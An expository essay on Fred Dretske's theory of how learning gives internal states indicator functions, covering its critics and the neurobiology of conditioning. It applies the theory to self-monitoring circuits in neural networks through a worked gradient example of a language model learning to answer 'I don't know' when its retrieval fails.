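# Learned indicator functions and self-monitoring circuits in trained neural networks

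## What are indicators, functions and self-monitoring circuits?

In the philosophy of mind, an indicator function is the function of indicating that some condition holds. The philosopher Fred Dretske used the idea to explain how a physical state, such as the firing of some neurons, can represent something and can also misrepresent it. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that a state can acquire this function through learning. When an animal learns to act on an internal state because that state correlates with some condition, the state acquires the function of indicating the condition. Artificial neural networks also change through training, and some of the activity inside them correlates with other activity inside them. Whether a part of a network that tracks the network's own states has the function of tracking them depends on what a function is and on what training does to a network.

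### Indication

Dretske starts with natural signs. A tree in a seasonal climate usually adds one ring a year, so twelve rings in a stump indicate that the tree lived for twelve years. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) describes a tree whose fifth ring is much wider than the others. The ring's width indicates that the tree grew most vigorously in its fifth year and, if the tree stood in an arid place, that an unusual amount of rain fell that year. It indicates these things even if no one ever cuts the tree down and looks. The metal strip in a thermostat indicates the room's temperature in the same way. The strip is made of two metals, and it bends as the room warms because one expands more than the other.

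In a broad sense, then, an indicator is an internal state whose occurrence correlates with some condition. Dretske's own definition is stricter. In Dretske (1983), *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows. (His later theory of mental content replaces k with fixed background conditions, because knowledge is one of the things the theory should help explain.) A fuel gauge carries the information that some fuel is left only if, given the reading, there is no chance that the tank is empty.

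Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a signal to make a fact certain before it counts as carrying the information that the fact holds. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each with probability 0.91, without carrying the information that s is both, because the joint probability may fall below 0.9. Second, information could be lost along a chain. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A less than 0.9 probable, and so fail to carry the information about A even though each link meets the threshold. Third, Dretske wants information to be able to give a person knowledge, and someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know, from the mixture alone, that the ball is red.

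The strict definition is hard to meet because few correlations in nature are perfect. A tree may not grow a ring in a bad enough year, for example. Dretske answers that indication holds only under certain background conditions, and sometimes only locally. When the doorbell rings in his neighbourhood, someone is at the door, so the ring indicates a visitor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* adds that if people started making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels would ring them, and the same sound would no longer indicate a visitor. In their summary of Dretske, Lockery and Stich require only a strong correlation. That looser standard is more useful for neural networks, where almost every correlation has exceptions.

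One state also indicates many things. Anything that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, gives the example of a rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a bar that delivers food. The experimenter closes a switch that turns on a light and connects the bar to the food supply. After some training, the rat presses the bar whenever the light is on. Some state of the rat's brain indicates that the light is on, and the same state indicates that the switch is closed, that the experimenter is in the lab, that the city's power grid is working, and that pressing the bar will now produce food.

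### Error and function

An indicator cannot be wrong. This follows directly from the strict definition, on which the state never occurs without the condition it indicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* compares a patient's spots with a sentence. If Colleen's spots mean measles in the way that smoke means fire, then she has measles, but the sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing whether or not she has them.

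Under the looser definition, a state can occur without the condition, but this only weakens the correlation and doesn't make the occurrence a mistake. Suppose a state occurs with cats 95 times in 100, and on one of the other five occasions a piece of crumpled paper blew past. One could say that the state indicates cats and was wrong that time, or equally that it indicates cats or crumpled paper and was right that time. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in "cats or crumpled paper".

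Functions allow for error because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. The pineal gland has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin, and a diseased gland that can no longer secrete any still has that function, which is why a doctor says it is malfunctioning. Similarly, a state whose function is to indicate F keeps that function when it occurs without F, and so it misrepresents. Dretske reserves "representation" for states that have the function of indicating something. A metal strip in a drawer indicates the temperature but does not represent it. Once an engineer builds the strip into a thermostat, it represents the temperature, and if it jams in its curved position while the room cools, it misrepresents the room as warm.

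Dretske argues in *Explaining Behavior* that only a system that can get things wrong has, "in its power to get things right, something approximating meaning" (quoted in Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content*).

A function can also pick out one condition from the many that a state indicates. The height of the mercury in a glass tube depends on both temperature and air pressure. People could use the tube to measure either, and its function determines which one it measures. But functions may not always narrow the conditions down far enough. Stich agrees that the rat's state does not have the function of indicating that the power grid is working. But he sees no way to decide whether its function is to indicate the light, or that pressing the bar will bring food, or that pressing it will bring a bit of Rat Chow in particular.

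Functions can arise in more than one way. A derived function comes from people who design or use a thing for a purpose, as the engineer did with the metal strip. An evolved function comes from selection among ancestors. Suppose some rabbits froze when certain neurons fired at the sight of a dog, and so escaped and left more young. Those neurons in their descendants then have the function of indicating dogs. A learned function comes from changes within one individual's history, such as those produced by the rat's training in the box.

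Dretske later called evolved indicator functions "systemic" and learned ones "acquired", as Skokowski explains in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*. He held that both give rise to natural rather than conventional representations. This contrast matters to him because a derived function can't help explain minds. The strip has its function because of the engineer's beliefs and goals, which are already about something.

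### Neural networks and their training

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple units. Each unit takes the numbers coming from earlier units, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule, for example replacing a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay as they are until training alters them. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text and gives a probability for every word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

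Training adjusts the network's weights, which usually start as random numbers, to reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's output is. For a language model, the loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If that probability was 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; if it was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The gradient is a list with one entry for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent uses the gradient to nudge every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the step with new text, often millions of times. In ordinary training, the developers choose the data, the loss and the layout of the network, but not what any particular unit will respond to.

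Developers usually train language models in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples that developers pick, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward, and training raises it, whereas the earlier stages lower a loss.

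### Monitors

A self-monitoring circuit, or monitor for short, is a part of a network whose activity tracks another state of the same network. It may be a single unit or a large group of units.

As a hypothetical example, suppose someone asks a language model who wrote a certain novel. If the novel is famous, the early layers produce a pattern of activations that leads the later layers to output the author's name. If it is obscure, no such pattern forms, and the model fails to retrieve the name. Suppose also that one unit in a later layer, U, is inactive when the pattern has formed and active when it has not, and that its outgoing connections make the words "I don't know" more probable. U is a monitor, and the connections through which it affects the output are its read-out.

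A researcher could check the correlation by recording U's activation over 2,000 questions. Suppose U is active in 950 of 1,000 failed searches and in 30 of 1,000 successful ones. The search then failed in about 97% of the cases where U was active. That falls short of Dretske's strict standard, but it makes U a good indicator in the broad sense. Like the rat's state, U will also indicate other things. Its activity will probably correlate with how obscure the novel is, how rarely the title appeared in the pretraining text, and whether the model is about to write "I don't know".

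U was also active in 30 successful searches. In these cases the pattern for the author's name had formed, but the model may still have answered that it did not know. If U merely correlates with failed searches, these cases only weaken the correlation slightly. If U's function is to indicate failed searches, it misrepresented the state of the network 30 times. Both descriptions fit the same recordings, so running the experiment for longer would not help to choose between them.

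U can therefore correlate with the failure without having the job of indicating it, and the philosophical problem about trained monitors is what else that job requires. On Dretske's view, U's history could give it the job, if training connected U to "I don't know" because U's activity goes with failed searches. Someone who thinks that all such functions are derived would look instead at the intentions of the developers, who may never have heard of U.

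Philosophical theories of consciousness face the same gap. Inner-sense theories hold that a mental state is conscious when an internal scanner represents it, much as the eyes and ears represent the outside world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* traces the idea to John Locke in 1690 and names David Armstrong (1968) and William Lycan (1996) among its modern defenders. In Armstrong's well-known example, a driver "comes to" after miles of driving with his mind elsewhere. He must have been seeing the road, yet he was not aware of seeing it. In the chapter *Introspection* (1968), Armstrong calls introspection "a self-scanning process in the brain" and argues that people need it even for mental arithmetic, to keep track of the stage they have reached. The University of Hong Kong's *Monitoring consciousness* quotes Lycan's definition of the scanners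 as attention mechanisms that "have the job of" relaying or coordinating information about psychological events. The theory therefore already assumes that scanners have functions. It must also allow for error, since Armstrong accepts that a person's fear can cause the false introspective impression that he is angry. This is a mistake only if the scanner's state is about anger even though fear caused it, and a correlation cannot make the state about anger. The Hong Kong page raises the awkward case of a sewage system with a light that shows whether the whole system is working normally. The engineers who installed the light gave it its function, but a scanner in a brain must get its function some other way, possibly through learning.

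## How does learning give an indicator its function, according to Dretske?

Dretske developed his account of learned functions while trying to explain how the content of a belief can affect what a person does. Suppose Clyde walks to the kitchen because he wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge. Nerves fire, which makes his muscles contract and his legs move. A physiologist could in principle describe this sequence without mentioning what any of Clyde's brain states are about. Young (2012), in *Grounding Mental Content*, retells Dretske's comparison with a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass would break even if they meant nothing. In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske tried to show that the content of a belief, unlike the meaning of the soprano's words, does affect what happens, and his argument depends on what happens when an animal learns.

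### Behaviour and its two kinds of cause

Dretske begins by distinguishing behaviour from movement. If an experimenter lifts a rat's paw onto a lever, the paw moves but the rat has not done anything. When the rat presses the lever on its own, the main cause of the movement lies inside the rat. Dretske calls this internal cause C and the movement M, and identifies the behaviour with the whole process of C causing M.

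As Young explains, Dretske supports this with a case in which the effect comes late. An assassin shoots a man on 12 October, and the man dies on 15 October. The assassin had not yet killed him on the 12th and did nothing to him on the 15th, so the killing seems to be a process that begins with the shot and ends with the death. Young finds this unconvincing for simple acts such as waving a hand, which we ordinarily think of as single events. But the rest of Dretske's argument needs only the weaker point that one can ask why C causes M as well as why M happened.

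Lockery and Stich illustrate the difference between triggering and structuring causes with a thermostat wired to a friend's garage door. On a warm day, heat bends the metal strip in the thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and the current starts the door's motor. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause. It explains why the door opens at that moment, but not why the thermostat controls the door rather than the furnace or the doorbell. The structuring cause is whatever led to that wiring. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did the wiring as a joke.

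Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, describes another of Dretske's examples. A terrorist plants a bomb in a general's car, and it goes off when the general turns the ignition key. The general triggers the explosion, but the terrorist is the reason turning the key causes an explosion instead of starting the engine. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), Dretske uses a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

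Dretske leaves triggering causes to physiologists. He proposes that what C indicates can be part of the structuring cause, and so help explain why C leads to M rather than to some other movement. This is true of an ordinary thermostat, but only because an engineer understood what its metal strip indicates. Dretske needs a case in which an indicator becomes connected to a movement because of what it indicates, without someone who understands what it indicates making the connection.

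### How learning recruits an indicator

Dretske's main example is a rat in a Skinner box. The rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Before training, some states of the rat's brain already indicate that the light is on, but none of them makes the rat press. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. After enough repetitions, one of the states that indicate the light is on starts to cause pressing. Dretske calls this process recruitment.

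A simplified learning rule with invented numbers shows the role of the correlation. Suppose the rat presses 1,000 times, and only the 500 presses made with the light on bring food. State C occurs during 95% of the presses in the light and 5% of those in the dark. Another state, V, tracks the hum of a ventilator unrelated to the light and occurs during half of the presses in each condition. Each press that brings food adds one unit to the connection between every active state and pressing, and each press that brings nothing subtracts one. C accompanies 475 rewarded presses and 25 unrewarded ones, so its connection gains 450 units. V accompanies 250 of each, so its connection gains nothing overall. If C had not correlated with the light, its connection would have gained nothing either.

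The correlation would have made no difference if the food had not depended on the light. Suppose every press brings food. C and V then each accompany 500 presses, all rewarded, and each gains 500 units. C still correlates with the light, but the correlation doesn't explain why C now causes pressing. The rule responds to the difference between P(food | press, C) and P(food | press, not C). These are 0.95 and 0.05 when food depends on the light, and both are 1 when every press brings food. So a full explanation of why C gained control of the lever in the original experiment, and V did not, must mention that C correlates with the light.

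Dretske concludes that C now has the function of indicating the light. He writes that C acquires its meaning "at the very moment" when the fact that it indicates the light begins to explain something (quoted by Lockery and Stich). The engineer gave the metal strip a job by connecting it to the furnace because of what the strip indicates. Learning connected C to the lever for the same kind of reason, though no one intended it. From then on, C can also be wrong. If a reflection from the window sets C off while the light is off, the rat presses the lever, and C misrepresents the light as on.

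Dretske regards C as a simple belief, or "proto-belief", because it guides the rat as a map guides a traveller. Ludwig (1993) explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that Dretske identifies a basic desire for a result with the animal's readiness to link an indicator to a movement when the movement brings that result. A rat without such a desire for food would never have learned to press.

It is less obvious why a history of this kind should amount to a function. Dretske never defines the term, as Stich complains. Richardson turns to Larry Wright, who proposed in 1973 that the function of X is F if X is there because it does F, and F is a consequence of X's being there. C was in the rat's brain before the training began, so the formula has to be applied to C's control over pressing, which the training does explain. C has that control because it indicates the light, and as a result the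 rat's pressing now follows the light. With this change, Dretske's claim is an ordinary case of explaining why something is there by what it does.

### The recruitment test

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, puts Dretske's requirements into a form that one can apply to any system that learns. For an output of type B to count as an action on Dretske's theory, three conditions must hold:

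1. Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in an R-state.
3. This learning happens in part because R-states correlate with E.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. As the bird explores, it pecks at some pellets and finds them palatable, and the visual state comes to cause pecking. Before the bird learned this, the state only carried information about red pellets. The bird now uses it as an indicator of them, which for Dretske means that the state represents them. Butlin wants to know which machine-learning systems are agents, but the same three conditions can also be used to test whether learning has given a state an indicator function.

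The requirement that the correlation help to explain the learning is the hardest to satisfy and the hardest to check. The rat that gets food for every press does not meet it. C correlates with the light, and the rat has learned to press when in C, but it has also learned to press in every other state. An observer who watched the trained rat only with the light on could not tell it from a rat that had learned to press only when the light is on. The observer would have to know how the rat was trained, or turn the light off and see whether it stops pressing.

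Some systems meet the correlation condition and act on the correlated state without having learned to. Dretske discusses the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state inside the plant must correlate with the season and cause the change, but the plant did not learn this, so Dretske does not count the change as governed by thought. Daniel Dennett has asked why learning should matter so much, when evolution or design could produce the same arrangement.

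### Conditioning in the nervous system

Dretske described conditioning in very general terms, and he could have been wrong about what happens in brains. Lockery and Stich checked his description against the neurobiology of 1989. They found good evidence for states like C, since Vernon Mountcastle's work on touch and David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on vision had shown that the activity of particular neurons varies with particular stimuli. They also found evidence for sites that could serve as M. Experimenters had known since Charles Sherrington's work that stimulating the right part of the brain or spinal cord can produce a twitch, a scratch or a blink.

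Researchers knew much less about how the two become connected in operant conditioning, in which the reward depends on what the animal does. Lockery and Stich therefore turned to classical conditioning, in which the reward or punishment follows a stimulus whatever the animal does, as meat powder followed the bell in Pavlov's experiments. They argue that the two kinds of conditioning are alike in the respect that matters to Dretske. In both, many of an animal's internal states could come to control a movement, and the one that does is the one that indicates the stimulus paired with the reward or punishment.

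The best-studied case was the sea slug *Aplysia*. When something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, the animal pulls its gill into a cavity on its back. Sensory neurons in the siphon connect directly to the motor neurons that move the gill. A shock to the tail makes the animal withdraw the gill much more strongly. Experimenters paired activity in one siphon neuron with shocks to the tail. Afterwards, activity in that neuron led to a larger gill response, but activity in a second, unpaired siphon neuron did not. Further work traced the change to the synapse, the junction between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron. In the resulting model, a third kind of neuron responds to the shock and strengthens only the synapse of the sensory neuron whose activity was paired with the shock.

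This closely matches Dretske's description. Each sensory neuron indicates touch on one region of the siphon, and the slug's nervous system strengthens the connection of the neuron whose activity predicted the shock. An electrician runs a new wire from the thermostat to the motor, whereas in *Aplysia* the connection already exists and training strengthens it. Lockery and Stich reply that this difference does not matter, because Dretske only needs the indicator's correlation to explain why training strengthened one connection rather than others. The evidence is still limited to a simple reflex and classical conditioning, while Dretske's own example is operant. Lockery and Stich themselves thought it too early to say how general the mechanism is.

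An indicator can control movement without passing Dretske's test. Owls, for example, have neurons that fire only when a sound comes from one particular region of space. The owl's brain locates the sound by comparing its timing and loudness at the two ears, and the signals go on to a part of the brain that turns the head towards the sound. Richardson concludes that this system does not support Dretske's theory, because it is hardwired. Richardson thinks a second hearing system supports the theory better. It uses cues available to a single ear, and some of its results reach the auditory cortex, which animals need to learn to tell sounds apart. But this shows only that the system's states are where learning could recruit them. They would pass Dretske's test only if learning also connected them to some behaviour because of what they indicate.

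### Can the function explain the behaviour?

Most of Dretske's critics accept that something like recruitment happens but deny that it gives meaning a role in explaining behaviour. In *Dretske on the explanatory role of belief*, Baker (1991) charged him with circularity. According to Richardson, the charge is that Dretske must hold both that a state has meaning because it has a structuring role in producing behaviour and that it has this role because it has meaning. Baker sees a sign of this circularity in Dretske's wording, which sometimes slips from "has the function of indicating" to "indicates". When the rat's training begins, C indicates the light but does not have the function of indicating it. C gets that function by being recruited, so the function cannot be why learning recruited it.

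Dretske replied that a state might get its meaning from one causal role and later acquire a different role because of that meaning. Baker answered that Dretske could not say this while also holding that a state gets its meaning from the structuring role that the meaning explains. Richardson agrees with Baker and tries to repair the theory by allowing a state to have a function before it controls any movement. Newborn babies have far more synapses than they will keep, and the nervous system gradually eliminates those that sensory signals rarely pass through. Richardson takes this to show that the surviving connections already have a "standby function" of indicating something. For example, a sloth that tree frogs have startled several times may have a state that represents tree frogs, though the sloth never does anything about them. Later learning could then recruit the state to control movement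 because of what it already represents.

This removes the circularity, but it also removes the part of Dretske's theory that tied a state's function to what the animal learned to do. A sloth's frog-detecting state fails the recruitment test because no output depends on it. Synaptic pruning is also a poor substitute for recruitment, because it preserves connections that carry many signals, whether or not anything has depended on what those signals correlate with.

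Ludwig makes a similar objection about timing. By the time C has the function of indicating the light, it already causes pressing, so the function comes too late to explain why C causes pressing. The explanation is that C indicated the light during training. When Ludwig presented this objection at a meeting in 1991, Dretske replied that the function still matters as a pointer to the earlier facts that are the real causes. Ludwig asks why, in that case, we don't simply mention those facts.

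He also gives a more formal version. Let I be the fact that C indicated the light, and let W be the fact that C causes some movement. On Dretske's analysis, "C represents the light" means "W because I". If C causes pressing because C represents the light, then C causes pressing because (W because I). Whatever explains why C causes pressing must also explain why C causes some movement, so W because (W because I). But I explains W, and the fact that I explains W is not another cause of W. Dretske could avoid this by saying that C represents the light simply because it once indicated the light, but then almost everything would represent something, since almost anything that has existed for a while has indicated something.

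Baker's argument and Ludwig's argument about timing are strong objections to Dretske's account of mental causation, but not to his claim that learning confers functions. Both critics allow that C's correlation with the light explains the wiring, and Ludwig's objection that the function comes too late assumes that C gets a function when learning recruits it. Someone who only wants to know whether a trained state has an indicator function can accept that the function results from the training and explains nothing about it.

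Ludwig has two further objections, which apply mainly to human belief. One is that we don't seem to need to know anything about people's past to explain what they do by their reasons. Even if we were convinced that a man had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still say he opened a window because he wanted fresh air. This suggests that a state could be a belief without a history of learning, but it doesn't suggest that a state with such a history lacks a function.

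The other objection is that beliefs have no fixed effect on behaviour. A person who believes that someone has insulted him may do nothing, return the insult, hit the other person or plan revenge, depending on what else he believes and wants. Learning therefore can't have recruited the belief to cause one particular movement. Dretske could say that learning recruits a state for a more flexible role, in which its effects depend on the other states present. Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could do this, because it responds only to what reaches the animal's senses, while the flexible role would have to suit what the belief is about in the outside world. This objection does limit the claim about learning, since recruitment is easiest to understand where a state has a steady effect on one kind of output, as C has on pressing.

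### Which facts explain the wiring?

Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, press the argument further in three steps. First, they argue that Dretske must divide meanings very finely if meanings are to be structuring causes, which they find deeply counterintuitive. Such a problem can arise when one rat learns to press a lever when a light comes on and another learns to pull a chain. If each rat has a state that means the light is on, as it is natural to say, that shared meaning cannot explain why one presses and the other pulls. For meaning to explain the difference, the two states would have to mean different things.

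Next, they argue that even such finely divided meanings are not the structuring causes, because facts about information are better candidates. On Dretske's view, C gets its meaning partly from the fact that it carried information about the light. But that fact is different from the fact that C has that meaning, and it already held before the training finished. They agree here with Baker and Ludwig, and like Baker and Ludwig's arguments, this one does not affect the claim about functions.

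Finally, Hofmann and Schulte argue that the structuring causes are facts of co-instantiation, meaning that C and the light occurred together on particular occasions, rather than facts about information. This objection is more serious for the recruitment test because it challenges the idea that C's indicating the light explains the wiring at all. In *Aplysia*, the synapse grows stronger when the sensory neuron is active at the same time as a shock to the tail. If an experimenter set off the neuron with an electrode, without anything touching the siphon, the same mechanism would still strengthen the synapse. Similarly, if a state of a rat's brain had no reliable connection with the light but happened to coincide with it throughout the training, the rat would learn to press in that state just as well.

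Dretske's defenders could reply that the reliable connection between C and the light is still a cause of the wiring, though an indirect one. In the usual case, C coincides with the light on 475 of 500 presses because light reaching the rat's eye produces C, and those coincidences explain the wiring. The lucky state coincides with the light only by chance, so Dretske can deny that it acquires the function of indicating the light. On this reading, the recruitment test still stands, but it also requires that the correlation during training have a source that would have kept it going.

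### How reliable must the indicator be?

If learning recruits a state because it indicates something, and indication in Dretske's strict sense allows no exceptions, then very little learning will count as recruitment. Stich illustrates the problem with Dretske's own example. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they feed on, and a bird that eats one soon learns to avoid them. It then also avoids viceroy butterflies, which look much the same but are harmless. Stich imagines a bird species whose range has only monarchs at one end and plenty of both butterflies at the other, with viceroys becoming steadily more common in between. A bird at the first end has an internal state that indicates monarchs, while a bird at the other end has one that indicates only "monarch or viceroy". Stich sees no principled way to say where along the range this change happens.

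According to Richardson, Dretske replied in 1990 that indication requires perfect reliability, so the bird's state indicates monarchs only where there is no chance of meeting a viceroy. Richardson objects that nothing physical is this reliable, since a strong wind could blow a viceroy into the monarchs' territory. If Dretske means only that the chance of error must be negligible, he has to say when a chance is negligible, and Stich's problem comes back. Dretske admitted that he had no principled answer, saying that the same difficulty "bedevils many areas of philosophy".

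Learning also responds to something other than the strict standard, namely whether a condition is more likely when a state occurs than when it does not, and how much is at stake. Suppose a rustling sound puts a small animal in a certain state 100 times in a season, and a predator is present on 10 of those occasions. Each time the animal hides, it loses one unit of feeding, and each time it fails to hide from a predator, it suffers harm equal to 50 units. It loses 100 units over the season if it always hides and 500 if it never does. An animal that can learn from such losses would do well to hide whenever it is in this state, even though nine out of ten alarms are false.

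This is a reason to give up strict indication, not the idea that learning confers functions. Butlin's conditions require only a correlation, and the state in the rat example was wrong 5% of the time. If the animal's alarm state has the function of indicating predators, it misrepresents on 90 occasions out of 100, which is not contradictory. Stich's gradient is also much less of a problem, because a correlation can weaken gradually without ending at any particular point. But the looser standard makes it harder to say which condition the state has the function of indicating, because the state correlates with even more conditions than it strictly indicates.

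### Which condition does learning select?

Lockery and Stich think that this problem prevents Dretske's theory from explaining human belief. Human beliefs can be very specific. Fred can believe that there is beer in the fridge without believing that there is stout, and he can believe that his wife's ring contains a diamond even if he could not tell a diamond from a fake. Oedipus believed that it would be good to marry Jocasta, but not that it would be good to marry his mother. Indication is not this specific, so Dretske's theory can explain such beliefs only if functions are.

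Suppose a bird has become ill from eating several monarch butterflies. It has also eaten a viceroy or two without harm, and one monarch that had stored no poison. Some state of the bird now makes it avoid butterflies that look like this. The state correlates with monarchs, with the larger class of monarchs and viceroys, and with the smaller class of poisonous monarchs. Dretske says that a state represents a condition if the fact that it indicates that condition explains why it causes the behaviour. Since the bird learned to avoid these butterflies only because the poisonous monarchs made it ill, Lockery and Stich conclude that on his theory the state represents poisonous monarchs.

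They find this implausible and use operant conditioning to show why. Suppose the experimenter rewards only some of the rat's presses while the light is on. By the same reasoning, the rat's state should represent only the flashes that go with rewarded presses. But the rat goes on pressing at the other flashes, and nothing in its visual system could tell the two kinds apart. It is much more natural to say that the rat has learned about the light. So the notion of function Dretske relies on seems not to fit how animals behave under partial reward.

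One remedy is to let the state represent whatever sets it off, as long as enough of these things went with reward in training, but this brings back the disjunction problem, because a state that represents everything that sets it off can never misrepresent. For the rat, the remedy gives the right answer, the light. For the bird, it gives both monarchs and viceroys, because the bird can't tell them apart, so the bird makes no mistake when it avoids a viceroy.

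Richardson describes Dretske's answer to a related problem. Certain ocean bacteria contain magnetosomes, small magnetic structures that point them towards magnetic north and so lead them down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A magnet held nearby can draw them up into that water. One could say that the magnetosome's function is to indicate magnetic north, and it succeeded, or that its function is to indicate safe water, and it failed. Dretske thinks animals that can learn by association are different, because they keep learning new signs of the same danger. If an animal's state always represents the same thing while the list of signs changes, it can't represent the list, so it must represent the danger the signs have in common.

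This is a reason to think that learning can direct a state at something beyond the immediate stimulus. But it does not help in the butterfly case, because if the bird learned to recognise monarchs by their flight as well as their colouring, poisonous and harmless monarchs would share the new sign. Dretske also assumes that the state's content stays the same as the signs change, which a critic could deny.

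Lockery and Stich accept part of Dretske's theory. They think he found a pattern of explanation that psychology needs. A complete account of a rat's neurons would show how the light makes it press the lever, but it would not explain why this rat presses and its identical twin does not. We would also need to know each rat's history and the conditions in which it learned. They doubt that talk of representation and misrepresentation adds anything to such a history, but they leave the question to future research on animals.

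The learning history rules out at least some candidates. In the worked example, the power grid was running during all 1,000 presses, including the 500 that brought no food. Its running therefore could not have helped to distinguish the presses that brought food from those that did not, which supports Stich's own judgement that the rat's state does not have the function of indicating the grid. The switch that turned on the light, however, was closed on exactly the presses that brought food, and the light was on for those same presses, so nothing in the training favoured responding to one over the other. An experimenter could later close the switch with the bulb removed to see whether the rat still presses. The result would show what triggers the rat's state, but not what the state has the function of indicating.

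## Does gradient descent connect a monitor to behaviour because of what it correlates with?

Training changes a network's weights by a known formula, so one can check the third condition of the recruitment test by calculation. Suppose a language model receives questions and either answers them or abstains by writing "I don't know". F is the state in which its search for the answer has failed, which happens on half of the questions. Answering earns a reward r of −1 under F, because the answer will be wrong, and +1 otherwise. Abstaining earns 0. A monitor c is active (c = 1) on 90% of the questions where F holds and on 10% of the others. The rest of the time it is inactive (c = 0). The network abstains with probability

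p = sigmoid(wc + b).

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 for zero, close to 1 for a large positive number and close to 0 for a large negative one. The weight w is the monitor's read-out, and b sets how often the network abstains when the monitor is inactive. Both start at 0, so at first the network abstains on half the questions whether or not the monitor is active.

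### The gradient of the read-out

The network answers with probability 1 − p and earns nothing when it abstains, so its expected reward is E[(1 − p)r], where E means the average over all questions. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so a small increase in w raises p by p(1 − p)c times that increase. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to w is therefore

E[−p(1 − p)cr].

At the start p is 0.5 on every question, which makes p(1 − p) equal to 0.25 and the gradient equal to −0.25 × E[cr]. There are four kinds of question:

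| Search | Monitor | Share of questions | r | cr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| failed | active | 0.45 | −1 | −1 |
| failed | inactive | 0.05 | −1 | 0 |
| succeeded | active | 0.05 | +1 | +1 |
| succeeded | inactive | 0.45 | +1 | 0 |

The average of cr is −0.45 + 0.05 = −0.40, so the gradient is 0.10. It is positive, so training increases w, and the network starts to abstain more often when the monitor is active.

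The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since r averages zero here, E[cr] is the covariance of c with r, and the gradient is 0.25 times the covariance of c with −r. A unit whose activity is unrelated to F is active equally often in both kinds of case, so its −1s and +1s cancel and its gradient is zero.

The expected reward is 0.40 × (p₁ − p₀), where p₁ is the probability of abstaining when the monitor is active and p₀ is the probability when it is inactive. It is 0 at the start of training and about 0.30 later, when w = 4 and b = −2. The best policy that uses c abstains when the monitor is active and answers otherwise, which earns 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. With a perfect monitor, the best policy would earn 0.50.

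A squared loss gives the same result. Let y be 1 under F, when the network should abstain, and 0 otherwise, and let the loss be E[(y − p)²]. Gradient descent moves w in proportion to 2E[(y − p)p(1 − p)c]. At the start this equals half the covariance of c with y. That covariance is 0.20, so the update is again 0.10.

### What the covariance explains

In this example the monitor passes the recruitment test. It correlates with F, and partly because of this correlation, the network learns to abstain when the monitor is active. If c had been active equally often whether or not the search had failed, w would have stayed at 0.

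The example is unusually simple, though, because the average reward for answering is zero. *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity* points out that the average product of two quantities is their covariance only if at least one of them averages zero. Suppose the search fails on only a fifth of the questions, so that the average reward for answering is 0.6. The covariance then contributes +0.064 to the gradient for c, and the average reward contributes −0.039, because anything that makes the network answer more often now increases the reward. The total is +0.025. For a unit that carries no information about F and is active half the time, the covariance contributes nothing and the average reward contributes −0.075, so its read-out changes three times as fast as the monitor's.

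This case is like that of the rat that gets food for every press. A change in a read-out during training does not alone show that training recruited the unit. The covariance part of the gradient measures how much the correlation contributed, which nobody could measure in the rat.

Some models of learning in the brain subtract the average reward. *Choice-correlated activity fluctuations underlie learning of neuronal category representation* (Engel, Chaisangmongkon and colleagues, 2015) simulates a network that learns to sort directions of motion into two categories. Its learning rule strengthens a connection when the reward is higher than expected and weakens it when the reward is lower, in proportion to the activity of the neurons it joins. The average change is therefore proportional to the covariance of reward and activity. If the covariance is zero, the connection only drifts at random.

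Some evidence suggests that real animals learn this way. In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023) let single fruit flies choose repeatedly between two odours in a Y-shaped arena and rewarded some choices by stimulating the flies' sugar-sensing neurons. The flies divided their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards they had received from each odour, which a learning rule that uses expected reward could explain. When the experimenters removed a dopamine receptor from the cells that respond to odours, the flies showed no detectable learning. Those cells distinguish the odours before training, and learning changes their output connections. This is close to what Dretske supposed about the rat, and the learning is operant, unlike the learning studied in *Aplysia*.

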